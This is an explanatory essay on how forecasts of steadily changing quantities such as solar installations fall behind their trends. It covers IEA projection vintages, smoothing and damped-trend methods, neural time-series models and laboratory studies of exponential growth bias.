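# How forecasts of steadily changing quantities fall behind, and what this implies for forecasts of AI capability

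## What counts as a steady trend, and how a forecast falls behind it

Some measured quantities move in the same direction for decades. Solar panels have become cheaper and more numerous, Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk, and the sea has risen. A quantity is *trend-driven* when its movement over years comes more from a persistent direction of change than from year-to-year noise. Forecasts of such quantities have often shown too little change, though many have been accurate and some have shown too much. Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do may also show too little change, and the record of these older forecasts is one source of evidence on whether they do.

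Solar power is a clear example. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year, and the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has for years charted the forecasts in successive editions against actual installations. Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*: the main scenario in each edition starts from the latest figure for annual installations and stays flat. A year later installations have grown, so the next edition starts higher and stays flat again. The 2018 edition even showed annual installations declining slowly to 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) pointed out. The world was then installing roughly 100 gigawatts (GW) a year. In 2025 it installed 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The 2025 *Outlook* again forecasts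 installations close to the current level, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

Each edition of a regularly reissued forecast is a *vintage*, and the time between making a forecast and the date it is about is the *lead time*. The 2018 vintage had a lead time of seven years for 2025. Comparing vintages can reveal a problem before the outcome is known. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* compared three vintages of a different IEA publication, on renewable power in general, for the same five-year period. The 2021 vintage forecast 1,496 GW of new capacity. The 2022 vintage raised that by 424 GW, to a total 28% higher than in the 2021 vintage and 76% higher than in the 2020 vintage. One upward revision may only reflect new information, but a long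 run of them suggests that something in the method keeps making the forecasts too low.

*Lag* means repeatedly forecasting less change than occurs, and *overshoot* is the opposite error. Both terms refer to the amount of change, not the level, so forecasts of falling panel prices lag when they are too *high*. A single forecast that is too low for a rising quantity does not count as lag, because even an unbiased forecaster will be too low about half the time.

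### Forecasts and projections

The IEA does not accept that its *Outlook* contains forecasts. IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), which documents the scenarios, warns readers not to treat any of them as a forecast. A *forecast* is what its author expects to happen, while a *projection* is what would follow from stated assumptions, which its author may not believe.

In practice, projections and forecasts differ little. In IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the United Nations' climate science panel, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The World Bank glossary emphasizes that a projection depends on social and technological assumptions that may or may not come true. One publisher can issue both projections and forecasts. The IEA's annual report on renewables does call its figures a forecast. The most recent is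 for almost 4,800 GW of new capacity over 2026–2031, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026).

A projection can miss because its assumptions failed, or because the model responded wrongly to assumptions that held. If governments double their subsidies, a projection that assumed unchanged policy has not really been wrong. But this defence has limits. The scenario in Hoekstra's chart assumes that governments renew existing policies when they expire, and Koomey asks why a decade of growth under such policies should stop when the projection begins. The IEA itself now writes that its Current Policies Scenario tends to show slower adoption of new technologies than in recent years. Pielke (2025) also argues in *Hits and Misses* that a scenario has to be plausible to be of any practical use. It therefore seems fair to compare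 projections with outcomes, provided the assumptions are reported too.

### Stocks and flows

Hoekstra's chart shows a *flow*, the capacity added in one year. The *stock* is all the capacity installed so far. The two are easy to confuse, and the mistake is serious because a flat line for the flow means that the stock is still growing. Suppose the world goes on adding 600 GW of solar a year to a stock of 2,800 GW, roughly the total at the end of 2025. The stock then rises in a straight line to 3,400, 4,000, 4,600 GW and so on, while its percentage growth shrinks from 21% in the first year to about 10% in the sixth. A chart of the stock would show healthy expansion, but a chart of the flow would level off abruptly after years of steep growth, as if the industry had stalled.

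The trade press makes this mistake too. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) says solar capacity grew by around 12% in 2025, to about 2.8 terawatts (2,800 GW). But 600 GW added to a stock of about 2,200 GW is a rise of about 27%, and the 12% fits the growth in yearly additions.

A flow can also fall while the stock keeps rising. The IEA expects additions of all renewables together to drop by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW, after 21 record years in a row, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). Much of the drop comes from China, where new solar installations fell 55% in the first nine months as the country moved from fixed tariffs to auctions. The world will still end the year with far more renewable capacity than it started with, but the drop interrupts the trend in annual additions, and a forecast that 2026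 additions would match those of 2025 would be too high.

### Three errors in one invented series

The table shows a made-up quantity that is 100 in year 0 and grows by 20% a year. A forecaster in year 0 has only a preliminary figure of 95 and expects a rise of 10 a year. The last three columns show simple rules for comparison, explained below.

| Year | Measured | Forecast | No change | Same absolute rise | Same percentage rise |
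|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 105 | 100 | 117 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 115 | 100 | 133 | 144 |
| 3 | 173 | 125 | 100 | 150 | 173 |
| 4 | 207 | 135 | 100 | 167 | 207 |
| 5 | 249 | 145 | 100 | 183 | 249 |

The forecaster's starting level is off by 5, which on its own would make the forecast 5 too low in every year. The rate of change is the more serious mistake, at 10 a year against an actual average of about 30, because the error it causes grows with the lead time. By year 5 the forecast is 104 too low, and 99 of that comes from the rate. Better data would correct the starting level but not the rate. This happens on Hoekstra's chart, where each new forecast starts from an updated level but follows the same flat line.

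The measured series passes 200 in year 4. The forecast line, which climbs by 10 a year, passes that level in year 11, so the *threshold date* is seven years late. We can also measure the gap by looking back from year 5. The forecast for that year is 145, which was about the measured value in year 2, so the forecast is three years behind. Both figures are correct, so a claim that a forecast was "years off" means little unless the reader knows which gap is meant.

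When a quantity changes slowly, a small error in value means a large error in time. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an attempt by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy to learn from old forecasts, discusses a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have registered employment in 1990. The actual share in 1990 was 58.5%, and it had already reached 55% in 1985. The forecast was therefore 3.3 percentage points too low, or about five years too late. Mullins, who evaluated it in a 2018 study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated it as a forecast of when the share would reach 55.2% and marked it incorrect. Open Philanthropy thought it more reasonable to call it a nearly correct forecast of the share in 1990.

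### Absolute change, percentage change and logarithmic scales

The invented series grows by a constant percentage, so it rises by more each year, from 20 in the first year to more than 41 in the fifth. It curves upward on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (100 to 200 takes up as much room as 200 to 400). The forecast rises by a constant 10 a year, so it is straight on an ordinary axis and flattens on a logarithmic one. People sometimes disagree about whether a trend is "slowing down" only because they are looking at different axes.

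The choice between a fixed amount and a fixed percentage matters even more for falling quantities. Something that starts at 100 and loses 10 a year reaches zero in year 10, but if it loses 10% a year, it is still at about 35 by then. A price can keep falling by a percentage indefinitely, whereas an area of summer ice can reach zero.

### Two reference forecasts

We can't tell whether a miss of 104 in year 5 is bad without a baseline to compare it with. A high success rate needs one too, because a forecaster can be right very often by forecasting easy things. Open Philanthropy found that most old long-range forecasting exercises offered no simple baseline, such as a straight-line extrapolation.

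Two simple rules serve as *reference forecasts* here. Under the *no-change forecast*, the quantity stays at its latest value. Under *trend extrapolation*, it keeps changing at its past rate. With latest value $y$ and a lead time of $h$ years, the no-change forecast is $y$. If the quantity has been changing by $d$ units a year, extrapolation in absolute terms gives $y + hd$. If it has been growing at a yearly rate $g$, extrapolation in percentage terms gives $y(1+g)^h$.

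The no-change forecast is sensible for some quantities. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods in a forecasting textbook, notes that the seasonal version, which repeats last January's figure for next January, is statistically optimal when each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus random noise. Many prices behave a little like this. A trend-driven quantity by definition does not, so almost anyone who gets the direction right and keeps the size of the change modest will beat the no-change forecast. Trend extrapolation is harder to beat. In the table, the forecaster misses year 5 by 104, which is better than the no-change forecast's miss of 149 but worse than the miss of 66 from extending the last absolute rise (from 83 to 100).

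The percentage rule has no error here only because the series was made up to have constant percentage growth. With real series, it isn't obvious in advance which rule will fit. The two extrapolations start from the same data but end at 183 and 249, and choosing different past years would give different rates again. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the outcome can make nearly any forecaster look foolish. A fair *back-test*, a trial of a method on past data, has to fix the rule beforehand and use only what people knew at the time. Strictly, the reference forecasts in the table should therefore start from 95 as well.

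### Ranges and calibration

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, but a *range* with a stated probability does. An 80% range should contain the outcome eight times out of ten. Forecasters are well *calibrated* if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. Someone who claims 90% confidence but is right only half the time is overconfident. Most of the old long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy looked at came with no usable statement of confidence.

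The best-known measurements come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected probability forecasts from political and economic experts. His calibration score is based on squared gaps between stated probability and actual frequency, so the square root of a score gives the typical gap. Open Philanthropy reports that experts scored 0.023 on questions one to two years ahead and 0.026 on questions mostly three to five years ahead, which are gaps of about 15 and 16 percentage points. Their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones fell somewhat more. The popular summary, that expert accuracy drops toward chance within five years, suggests a steeper decline. But Tetlock's questions covered topics like elections, regimes and defence budgets, and it isn't clear how much the results apply to quantities with a strong trend.

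A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who lags behind a trend can widen the ranges until they contain eight outcomes in ten, but the two misses will still both be on the same side. Successive editions of a forecast also tend to miss together, so ten bad solar projections in a row are much weaker evidence than ten bad forecasts of unrelated things.

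### Which forecasts people remember

This all requires a list of forecasts to test, and where the list comes from can determine the result. Quartz, like many outlets before it, has published a collection of predictions that are famous because they went badly wrong. Open Philanthropy noticed similar selection in more serious writing, where authors who think long-range forecasting works cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, and authors who think it fails cite a few disasters.

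Even careful reviews of past forecasts can be skewed by how they select cases. *What we got wrong*, from the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS), deliberately covers developments that people expected but that didn't happen, and leaves out surprises. That is sensible for studying false expectations, but it can't show how often change was faster than forecast. Selecting successful forecasts is no safer. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor overall judgment, because people who rely on intuition make many extreme predictions and are occasionally right, while people who weigh all the evidence seldom make such predictions.

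Scoring is also open to dispute. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) judged futurists' record fairly favourably, but a reader objected to individual scores. One of these marked as incorrect the novelist Robert Heinlein's 1949 statement that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

The obvious remedy is to choose the set of forecasts before looking at how they did, for example by taking everything one publisher put out. Lopez and colleagues did this in 2025 for the *World Energy Outlook* editions of 1993 to 2022. Those editions projected total energy demand largely accurately, pv magazine reports, but their projections for solar were far too low. Pielke, using the same data, points out that the editions of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, which the IEA had cut back substantially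 by 2010. Nuclear power has fallen short of all the agency's goal-driven scenarios since 2010, but these describe what meeting a climate target would take, so the shortfall is weaker evidence that the agency forecasts too high. Judging the agency by solar alone would suggest that it cannot see change coming, although its coal projections might suggest that it expects too much change.

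## Why a forecasting rule falls behind a trend

Even with good data and no pessimism, a forecaster can raise a forecast after every new figure and still stay behind for as long as the quantity keeps rising. Many standard forecasting rules treat part of each surprise as noise, which on a steady trend leaves the forecast behind by an amount we can calculate.

The simplest such rule is *simple exponential smoothing*. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, a set of course notes from Duke University, calls it the most widely used time series model in business. Each period the forecaster moves the forecast a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest measurement. If $F_t$ is the forecast for period $t$, $y_t$ is the measured value and $e_t = y_t - F_t$ is the error, then the next forecast is

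$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \alpha e_t$$

Nau interprets $\alpha$ as the share of the error that comes from a lasting change in level, and the rest comes from a one-off event. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule becomes the no-change forecast, and at $\alpha = 0$ the forecast never moves.

### The size of the lag

Suppose the quantity rises by $b$ every period. The next error is then

$$e_{t+1} = (y_t + b) - (F_t + \alpha e_t) = (1-\alpha)e_t + b$$

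The error stops changing when $e = (1-\alpha)e + b$, which gives $e = b/\alpha$.

Suppose a quantity has stood at 100, with a forecast that is exactly right, and then starts rising by 10 a period. The first error is 10. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the forecaster raises the forecast by 30% of the error, or 3, but the quantity rises by another 10, so the next error is 17. The errors after that are 21.9 and 25.3, and they approach 10/0.3, or about 33. Since 30% of that error is 10, the forecast then rises as fast as the quantity but stays about 33 units, or 3.3 periods, behind.

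Simple smoothing gives the same forecast for every future period, so it falls further behind a trend at longer lead times. *Time Series and Forecasting* (2002), a textbook chapter, gives the lag for a forecast $h$ periods ahead as $h + (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ periods. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $h = 5$, the lag is 7.3 periods, or 73 units in the example. The IEA's solar scenario starts from the latest figure, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 1$, so nearly all of its lag comes from the lead time.

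A small $\alpha$ keeps the forecast from reacting too much to noise. Nau tries several values on a noisy series whose level wanders without much overall trend. The best is about 0.3, with a typical error of 98 one period ahead, compared with 122 for the no-change forecast. But values from 0.2 to 0.5 do about equally well on this series, even though on a trend the forecast would lag by five periods at 0.2 and two at 0.5. Someone who tunes the rule on data like these could easily choose a value that lags badly once a trend begins.

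### Adding a trend

*Holt's method* adds an estimate of the trend. The forecaster now updates both a level $L$ and a rise per period $T$:

$$L_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(L_{t-1} + T_{t-1})$$
$$T_t = \beta(L_t - L_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)T_{t-1}$$

The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $L_t + hT_t$. An error of $e$ changes the trend estimate by $\alpha\beta e$. When the data follow a straight line, the trend estimate eventually settles at the true slope. It can stay there only if $e$ is zero, so the lag disappears.

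How soon the lag disappears depends on $\beta$. When Nau used software to find the values that minimised errors one period ahead, the result was $\beta = 0.008$, which averages the trend over more than a hundred periods. The trend makes little difference one period ahead, so tracking it closely does little to reduce those errors. Nau thought the resulting long-range forecast looked wrong and set $\beta$ to 0.1 by hand.

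Holt's method still lags when growth is a constant percentage. The annual rise then gets bigger every year, so the trend estimate lags behind it, as the level did before. At 40% growth a year, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the forecast for next year settles at about half the true value. Simple smoothing with the same $\alpha$ gives about 43%, so the trend term helps only a little.

A more responsive forecaster could extend the latest annual rise in a straight line. If the level was 0.71 last year and is 1 today, the line rises by 0.29 a year. The table compares this line with continued 40% growth and with a damped version of the line, which is explained in the next part.

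| Years ahead | 40% growth continues | Straight line | Damped line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 2.43 | 1.77 | 1.00 |

After five years, the straight line reaches 2.4 times today's level, while the true figure is 5.4 times. The line is only 8% too low in the first year, so it would look fairly good to someone who checked only one-year forecasts.

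A forecaster can avoid this by applying Holt's method to the logarithm of the series, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. But if growth stopped tomorrow, the forecast for year 5 would be 5.4 while the quantity was still at 1, an overshoot of 4.4. A straight-line forecast of the original series would overshoot by only 1.4.

### Damped trends

*Damped-trend* methods continue the latest trend but weaken it with each period ahead. The forecaster multiplies the trend by a damping factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1, once for the first period, twice for the second and so on:

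$$\text{forecast} = L_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,T_t$$

With $\phi = 1$ this is Holt's method, and with $\phi = 0$ the forecast is flat. For values in between, the forecast approaches a ceiling of $L_t + T_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$. The damped line in the table uses $\phi = 0.8$ and would never go above 2.14, however far ahead we forecast.

In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested this method on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, mostly business and economic data. Straight-line trends had typically overshot at long lead times. Damping lowered the average error from 18.1% to 16.2% over all lead times, and from 24.8% to 21.7% at 18 periods ahead, with no loss of accuracy at short range.

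But most of that gain came from erratic series. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined by type, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of these, and accuracy was about the same as with Holt's method. Among quarterly and monthly series it damped more than 70%, and accuracy improved. They also found that a commercial system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data at long lead times when the trend was strong. The competition result therefore supports damping as a default for a mixed collection of series, but gives much weaker support for damping a quantity that has risen steadily for decades.

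The later and larger M3 competition had 3,003 series. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, found that the best-fitting version of the method included damping in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. Among yearly series, however, 43% or 29% had a trend with no damping. The method does well on average partly because it can become Holt's method or a plain straight line when either fits the data better.

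They also interpret $\phi$ as the chance that a trend continues in each period. Suppose a quantity rises by $T$ a year until the trend ends at some random time. The chance that it is still rising in year $h$ is $\phi^h$, so the expected rise in that year is $\phi^h T$. Adding up these expected rises gives the damped formula exactly. A damped forecast can therefore be the average of many possible futures, in some of which the trend ends early, even if no single future follows the damped curve.

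Percentage trends also need damping, because they can overshoot badly. Gardner and McKenzie thought an undamped exponential trend was probably dangerous in an automatic system. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of two decades of research, identifies a robust way of damping percentage trends as the most important practical advance.

### Neural networks that shrink the trend

Some newer forecasting systems also flatten trends, although they have no built-in damping factor. *Time series foundation models* are neural networks trained on large collections of series so that they can forecast a new series without further fitting. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) tested such models on artificial series with known trends and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope. For a small version of the model Chronos, the forecast slope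 was 80% of the true slope when the trend was linear but only 36% when it was exponential. When there was no trend, Chronos was the most accurate method tested, because it did not forecast one.

On real data, Chronos beat exponential smoothing with a trend by a wide margin where trends were weak, but where trends were strong the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the artificial test, exponential smoothing with a straight-line trend surprisingly followed 98% of the exponential slope. This suggests that those series curved only gently, since a straight line could not keep up with growth as fast as 40% a year.

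Larger models also have trouble with fast growth. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of simple artificial series. All three models' forecasts were biased towards the historical average and underreacted to exponential growth. Extra training on exponential series cut several measures of Chronos-2's error by more than half. The network could evidently represent such growth, so at least part of the problem lay in what it had learned from its original training data. But extra training on all 28 kinds together helped only a little. In an example in *Time series saliency maps* (2025), another model, TimesFM, also underestimated the trend of an exponentially growing series.

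These models can also forecast too much change. In one test in *Foundation or Formula* (2026), a series had levelled off near 200. Three foundation models forecast that it would fall to between 98 and 146 within 48 periods, but it stayed near 200. The cause of the error is unknown, but a rule that only shrank trends towards zero would have forecast this series correctly.

### When caution is rational

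Imagine ten series that have each just risen 40%. Five will rise another 40% next year and five will stop, and nothing available today shows which is which. If the forecaster predicts growth of $g$ percent for all of them, the total squared error is

$$5(40-g)^2 + 5g^2$$

Suppose five of ten series keep growing by 40% and the other five stop, and a forecaster must give the same growth forecast for all ten. A forecast of 20% gives the smallest total squared error, 4,000 in squared percentage points. Forecasting 40% or 0% doubles it to 8,000. But the 20% forecast is too low for every series that continues and too high for every series that stops. Anyone who later studies only the five that grew will find that the forecast lagged behind all of them, and may conclude that the forecaster was biased.

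The choice of 20% depends on how we score errors. If we score by absolute error, any forecast from 0% to 40% does equally well, and if six of the ten were going to continue, the best forecast would be 40%. The choice also depends on what the client needs, since a grid operator who has to prepare for the growing series may care little about the average error.

A single year of caution provides little evidence about a forecaster's judgment, so it matters what the forecaster does next. If the five growing series will keep growing indefinitely, the forecaster can identify them from next year's data and should raise the forecast for those five to 40%. Staying at 20% would then be an avoidable mistake. But if every growing series has a 50% chance of stopping each year, 20% remains the right forecast for the survivors every year. Out of 320 growing series, about ten would still be growing after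 five years, and the forecasts for those ten would have been too low every year. Real trends probably fall between these two cases, so a trend that has lasted ten years usually deserves more trust than one that has lasted a single year.

A cautious forecaster who has the odds right can still forecast too low on average by compounding a one-year forecast. If five of the ten series grow at 40% a year for five years and the other five stay flat, their average level at the end is 3.2 times today's. Compounding the sensible one-year forecast of 20% gives only 2.5 times, because it misses how much the fast-growing series raise the average.

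An error is correctable if the forecaster could have predicted it from what they knew at the time. For example, a forecaster might use a straight line for a quantity that has long grown by a constant percentage, or a publisher might keep forecasting a flat line after having to raise it in every edition. If a rule fixed in advance would have improved the forecasts for the whole set of series, including those that stalled, that is evidence of a correctable defect.

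### Regressing errors on revisions

Economists have a test for this kind of predictable error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, asked whether changes in a forecast predict the error that remains. Let $x$ be the eventual outcome for some fixed date and $A_t$ the average forecast of it made in period $t$. The test is a regression of the error on the latest revision:

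$$x - A_t = c + s\,(A_t - A_{t-1}) + \text{unpredictable news}$$

If forecasters had used all available information, their last revision would not help predict the error, and the slope $s$ would be zero. A positive slope means that after an upward revision the outcome tends to exceed the revised forecast, so the revision was too small. A negative slope means that forecasters overreacted.

One way to get a positive slope is for some forecasters to be out of date. Suppose that each period a share $\lambda$ of them learn nothing new and repeat their old forecast, while the others switch to the best available forecast $E_t$. The average is then $A_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda A_{t-1}$, and rearranging gives

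$$E_t - A_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(A_t - A_{t-1})$$

The outcome differs from $E_t$ only by news that nobody could have known, so the slope is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010, working-paper version) estimated a slope of 1.23 (standard error 0.50) from professional economists' forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation came in 1.23 points above the new forecast on average. That implies $\lambda$ of about 0.55, as if forecasters updated every six to seven months.

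But the same slope can arise when everyone updates all the time. If each forecaster sees only a noisy signal, each should give it a weight $G$ of less than 1, much like $\alpha$ in exponential smoothing. Averaging the forecasts cancels some of the noise, but the average still gives new information a weight of only $G$, so the slope is $(1-G)/G$. The average forecast therefore reacts too slowly even though each person has made the best possible use of the information they had. According to the working paper, correcting for this would have cut the mean squared error of average forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. The economists in the US survey could not have made the correction themselves, because they don't see the average when they submit their forecasts.

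Reputation is another possible cause. A forecaster who dislikes revising may minimise the squared error plus a penalty $w$ times the squared revision, and the slope then equals $w$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this explains their results, since they found similar patterns in the expectations of consumers, who have no clients to impress. Fuhrer studied individual answers in surveys of American consumers and of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, and found that individuals also react too little when they revise, which is hard to explain by averaging alone. A positive slope therefore shows that the forecasts moved too little, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the cause was stale information, sensible caution, reputation or poor judgment.

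A slope of zero doesn't show that a forecaster is keeping up with a trend either. In the smoothing example, once the forecast has settled 33 units behind, every revision is 10 and every error is 33. Without variation, we can't estimate a slope or determine whether the error comes from $c$ or from $s$. The test is good at detecting a slow response to changing news, but it can miss a constant lag behind a perfectly steady trend, so we also have to look at the average error.

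A related check uses only the forecasts, without the outcomes. If forecasters fully use what they know, one revision should not predict the next. In the example with out-of-date forecasters, each revision includes a share $\lambda$ of the previous one, so upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions.

### Why twenty vintages are not twenty failures

If twenty independent, unbiased forecasts each had an even chance of being too low, all twenty would be too low about once in a million tries. Forecasts from twenty yearly editions of one publication are far from independent. The accuracy of the 2010 edition's forecast for 2015 depends on what happens from 2011 to 2015. The accuracy of the 2011 edition's forecast for 2016 depends on 2012 to 2016, so the two share four years out of five. If an unexpected boom begins in 2013, both will be too low for the same reason.

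Suppose each year brings an independent surprise, and the error of a five-year forecast is the sum of the surprises in those five years. The errors of neighbouring editions then have a correlation of 0.8, those of editions two years apart 0.6, and so on down to zero at five years. Because the forecasts overlap in this way, the average error of twenty editions is about as uncertain as the average error of four or five independent forecasts.

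Even that is probably too generous for a real boom. A single cause, such as falling costs, can raise growth for many years, so the yearly surprises are not independent. The publisher may also keep the same model and assumptions from one edition to the next. A slow rule adds to the effect because heavy smoothing produces long runs of errors with the same sign, as in Nau's examples. The revision test has this problem too, since errors and revisions from overlapping forecasts are not independent. A standard error that ignores the overlap will usually be too small.

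By the tenth edition, the publisher's staff could see that the earlier forecasts had been too low, so each further miss with the same method looks more like an error they could have corrected. But the twenty editions are still evidence about only one publisher and one boom.

Cherif's study of Chronos has the same problem on a smaller scale. Cherif forecast each of 36 series from eight starting dates, which gave 288 forecasts per method. For the significance tests, Cherif averaged the eight results within each series, leaving 36 observations, and warned that series from the same dataset were not fully independent. If they were averaged the same way, twenty editions of one solar forecast would count as a single observation.

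## How people extend trends in laboratory experiments

People who extend a trend by eye also tend to forecast too little change, especially when growth is fast. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by showing people the start of a series and asking them to continue it. The psychologists generate the series from a formula, so they can measure exactly how far each answer falls short of it.

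### Guessing at exponential growth

Much of this research goes back to *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by Wagenaar and Sagaria. Participants saw values for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated the value for the tenth year. These values grow by a factor of about $e$ (2.72) each year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Psychologists and economists call this underestimation *exponential growth bias*.

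Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted the answers to a simple model in which people multiply by $\alpha e^{\beta b}$ when the true yearly growth factor is $e^b$. Here $\alpha$ is usually 1 or slightly more, and $\beta$ is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Both equal 1 in a perfect answer. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that in the 1975 data $\beta$ was about 0.20 when people saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. With $\alpha = 1$, someone reading the numbers above would expect growth of 22% a year instead of 172%, and would predict about 400 for the tenth year. Someone looking at the graph would predict about 180.

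In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people's answers got worse when they were given more data. They showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. One group might see 3, 20 and 148, while another saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The students had 20 seconds to predict the value after another period of the same length. The table compares the answers that the fitted model implies for this curve with some other ways of continuing it.

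| Points shown | Typical answer | Straight line through last two points | Simplest polynomial through all points | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 404 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 520 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 580 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

With five or seven points, the typical answer was lower than a straight line through the last two points would give, so the students did worse than "thinking linearly", the usual description of this bias. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller when more points cover the same stretch. Students who saw fewer points gave larger answers, but they were no more sensitive to the growth rate, since $\beta$ stayed close to zero in every group.

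Another psychologist, Jones, had proposed that people fit the simplest polynomial to the points they are shown. This model matches people's answers well for three points, but it predicts that estimates should rise when people see more points, and the estimates fell. After years of argument, Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, regarded the underestimation as well documented but the mental process behind it as still unclear.

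The polynomials also pass through every point the students saw, so the data alone don't make 8,100 the only reasonable answer. The instructions asked for the value if the process went on "uninhibited", but they didn't say that it grew by a constant percentage. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect disagreement about what kind of process this was. I doubt this explains most of it, because answers of 320 are also far below the polynomial's value.

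The curves in the 1978 experiment also grew by 172% to 395% a year, far faster than most trends that professional forecasters extend. For a quantity growing 40% a year, even the straight-line forecast in the earlier table reached 45% of the true value after five years. The experiments are good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, but a figure like "below a tenth of the correct answer" shouldn't be applied to slower trends.

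### Damping of ordinary trends

People can also forecast too little change when trends are much gentler than these. Psychologists call this *trend damping*, whether or not it is justified. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and graphical presentation. The students' forecasts lay below the regression line when it rose and above it when it fell. The students also took too little account of the noise in a series when setting their confidence ranges.

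Eggleton had already reported in 1982 that noisier series produce more damping. His study and Bolger and Harvey (1993) also included series of independent values with no trend, where the best forecast is the average. People's forecasts fell between the average and the last value, so they were giving the last value too much weight. Anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust too little, was therefore a natural explanation for damping. A forecaster might start from the last value and add only part of the rise that the trend implies.

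In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested this explanation against two others. The first was that damping is an artefact of the experiments. Participants usually forecast many series in a row, and if they pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen, they will damp the steep ones. The second was that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually slows down. Populations, tumours and new technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, so someone who expects a steep rise to slow will often be right. This resembles the statistical case for damped trends, except that the forecaster learns from experience how much to damp.

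The explanations imply different forecasts for weak trends. Suppose the last value is $y$ and the trend adds $d$ per period. An anchored forecaster predicts $y + chd$ for $h$ periods ahead, with $c$ below 1, so the forecast falls short of the trend however weak the trend is. If people mix the trend they see with a trend they expect, they should damp steep trends and exaggerate weak ones.

### When people exaggerate a trend

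Harvey and Reimers found such exaggeration. In one experiment, they recruited 299 people in Britain, paid them about a dollar each plus bonuses for accuracy, and analysed the forecasts of 243. Each person saw graphs of a company's past sales, with 50 points scattered around a straight line. For each graph, they forecast the next eight points and then saw the outcomes. One group saw five fairly gentle slopes and the other group saw five steeper ones, with two slopes common to both. The table gives the average slope of the forecasts, in pixels per period.

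| True slope | Gentle group, low noise | Gentle group, high noise | Steep group, low noise | Steep group, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People extended the steepest line with a slope 13% too shallow when noise was low and 21% too shallow when it was high. These shortfalls are modest compared with those for exponential growth. People doubled the weakest slope when it was noisy. They also extended the same line differently depending on what else they had seen. With high noise, the gentle group extended a slope of 3.0 at 2.78, and the steep group extended it at 3.51.

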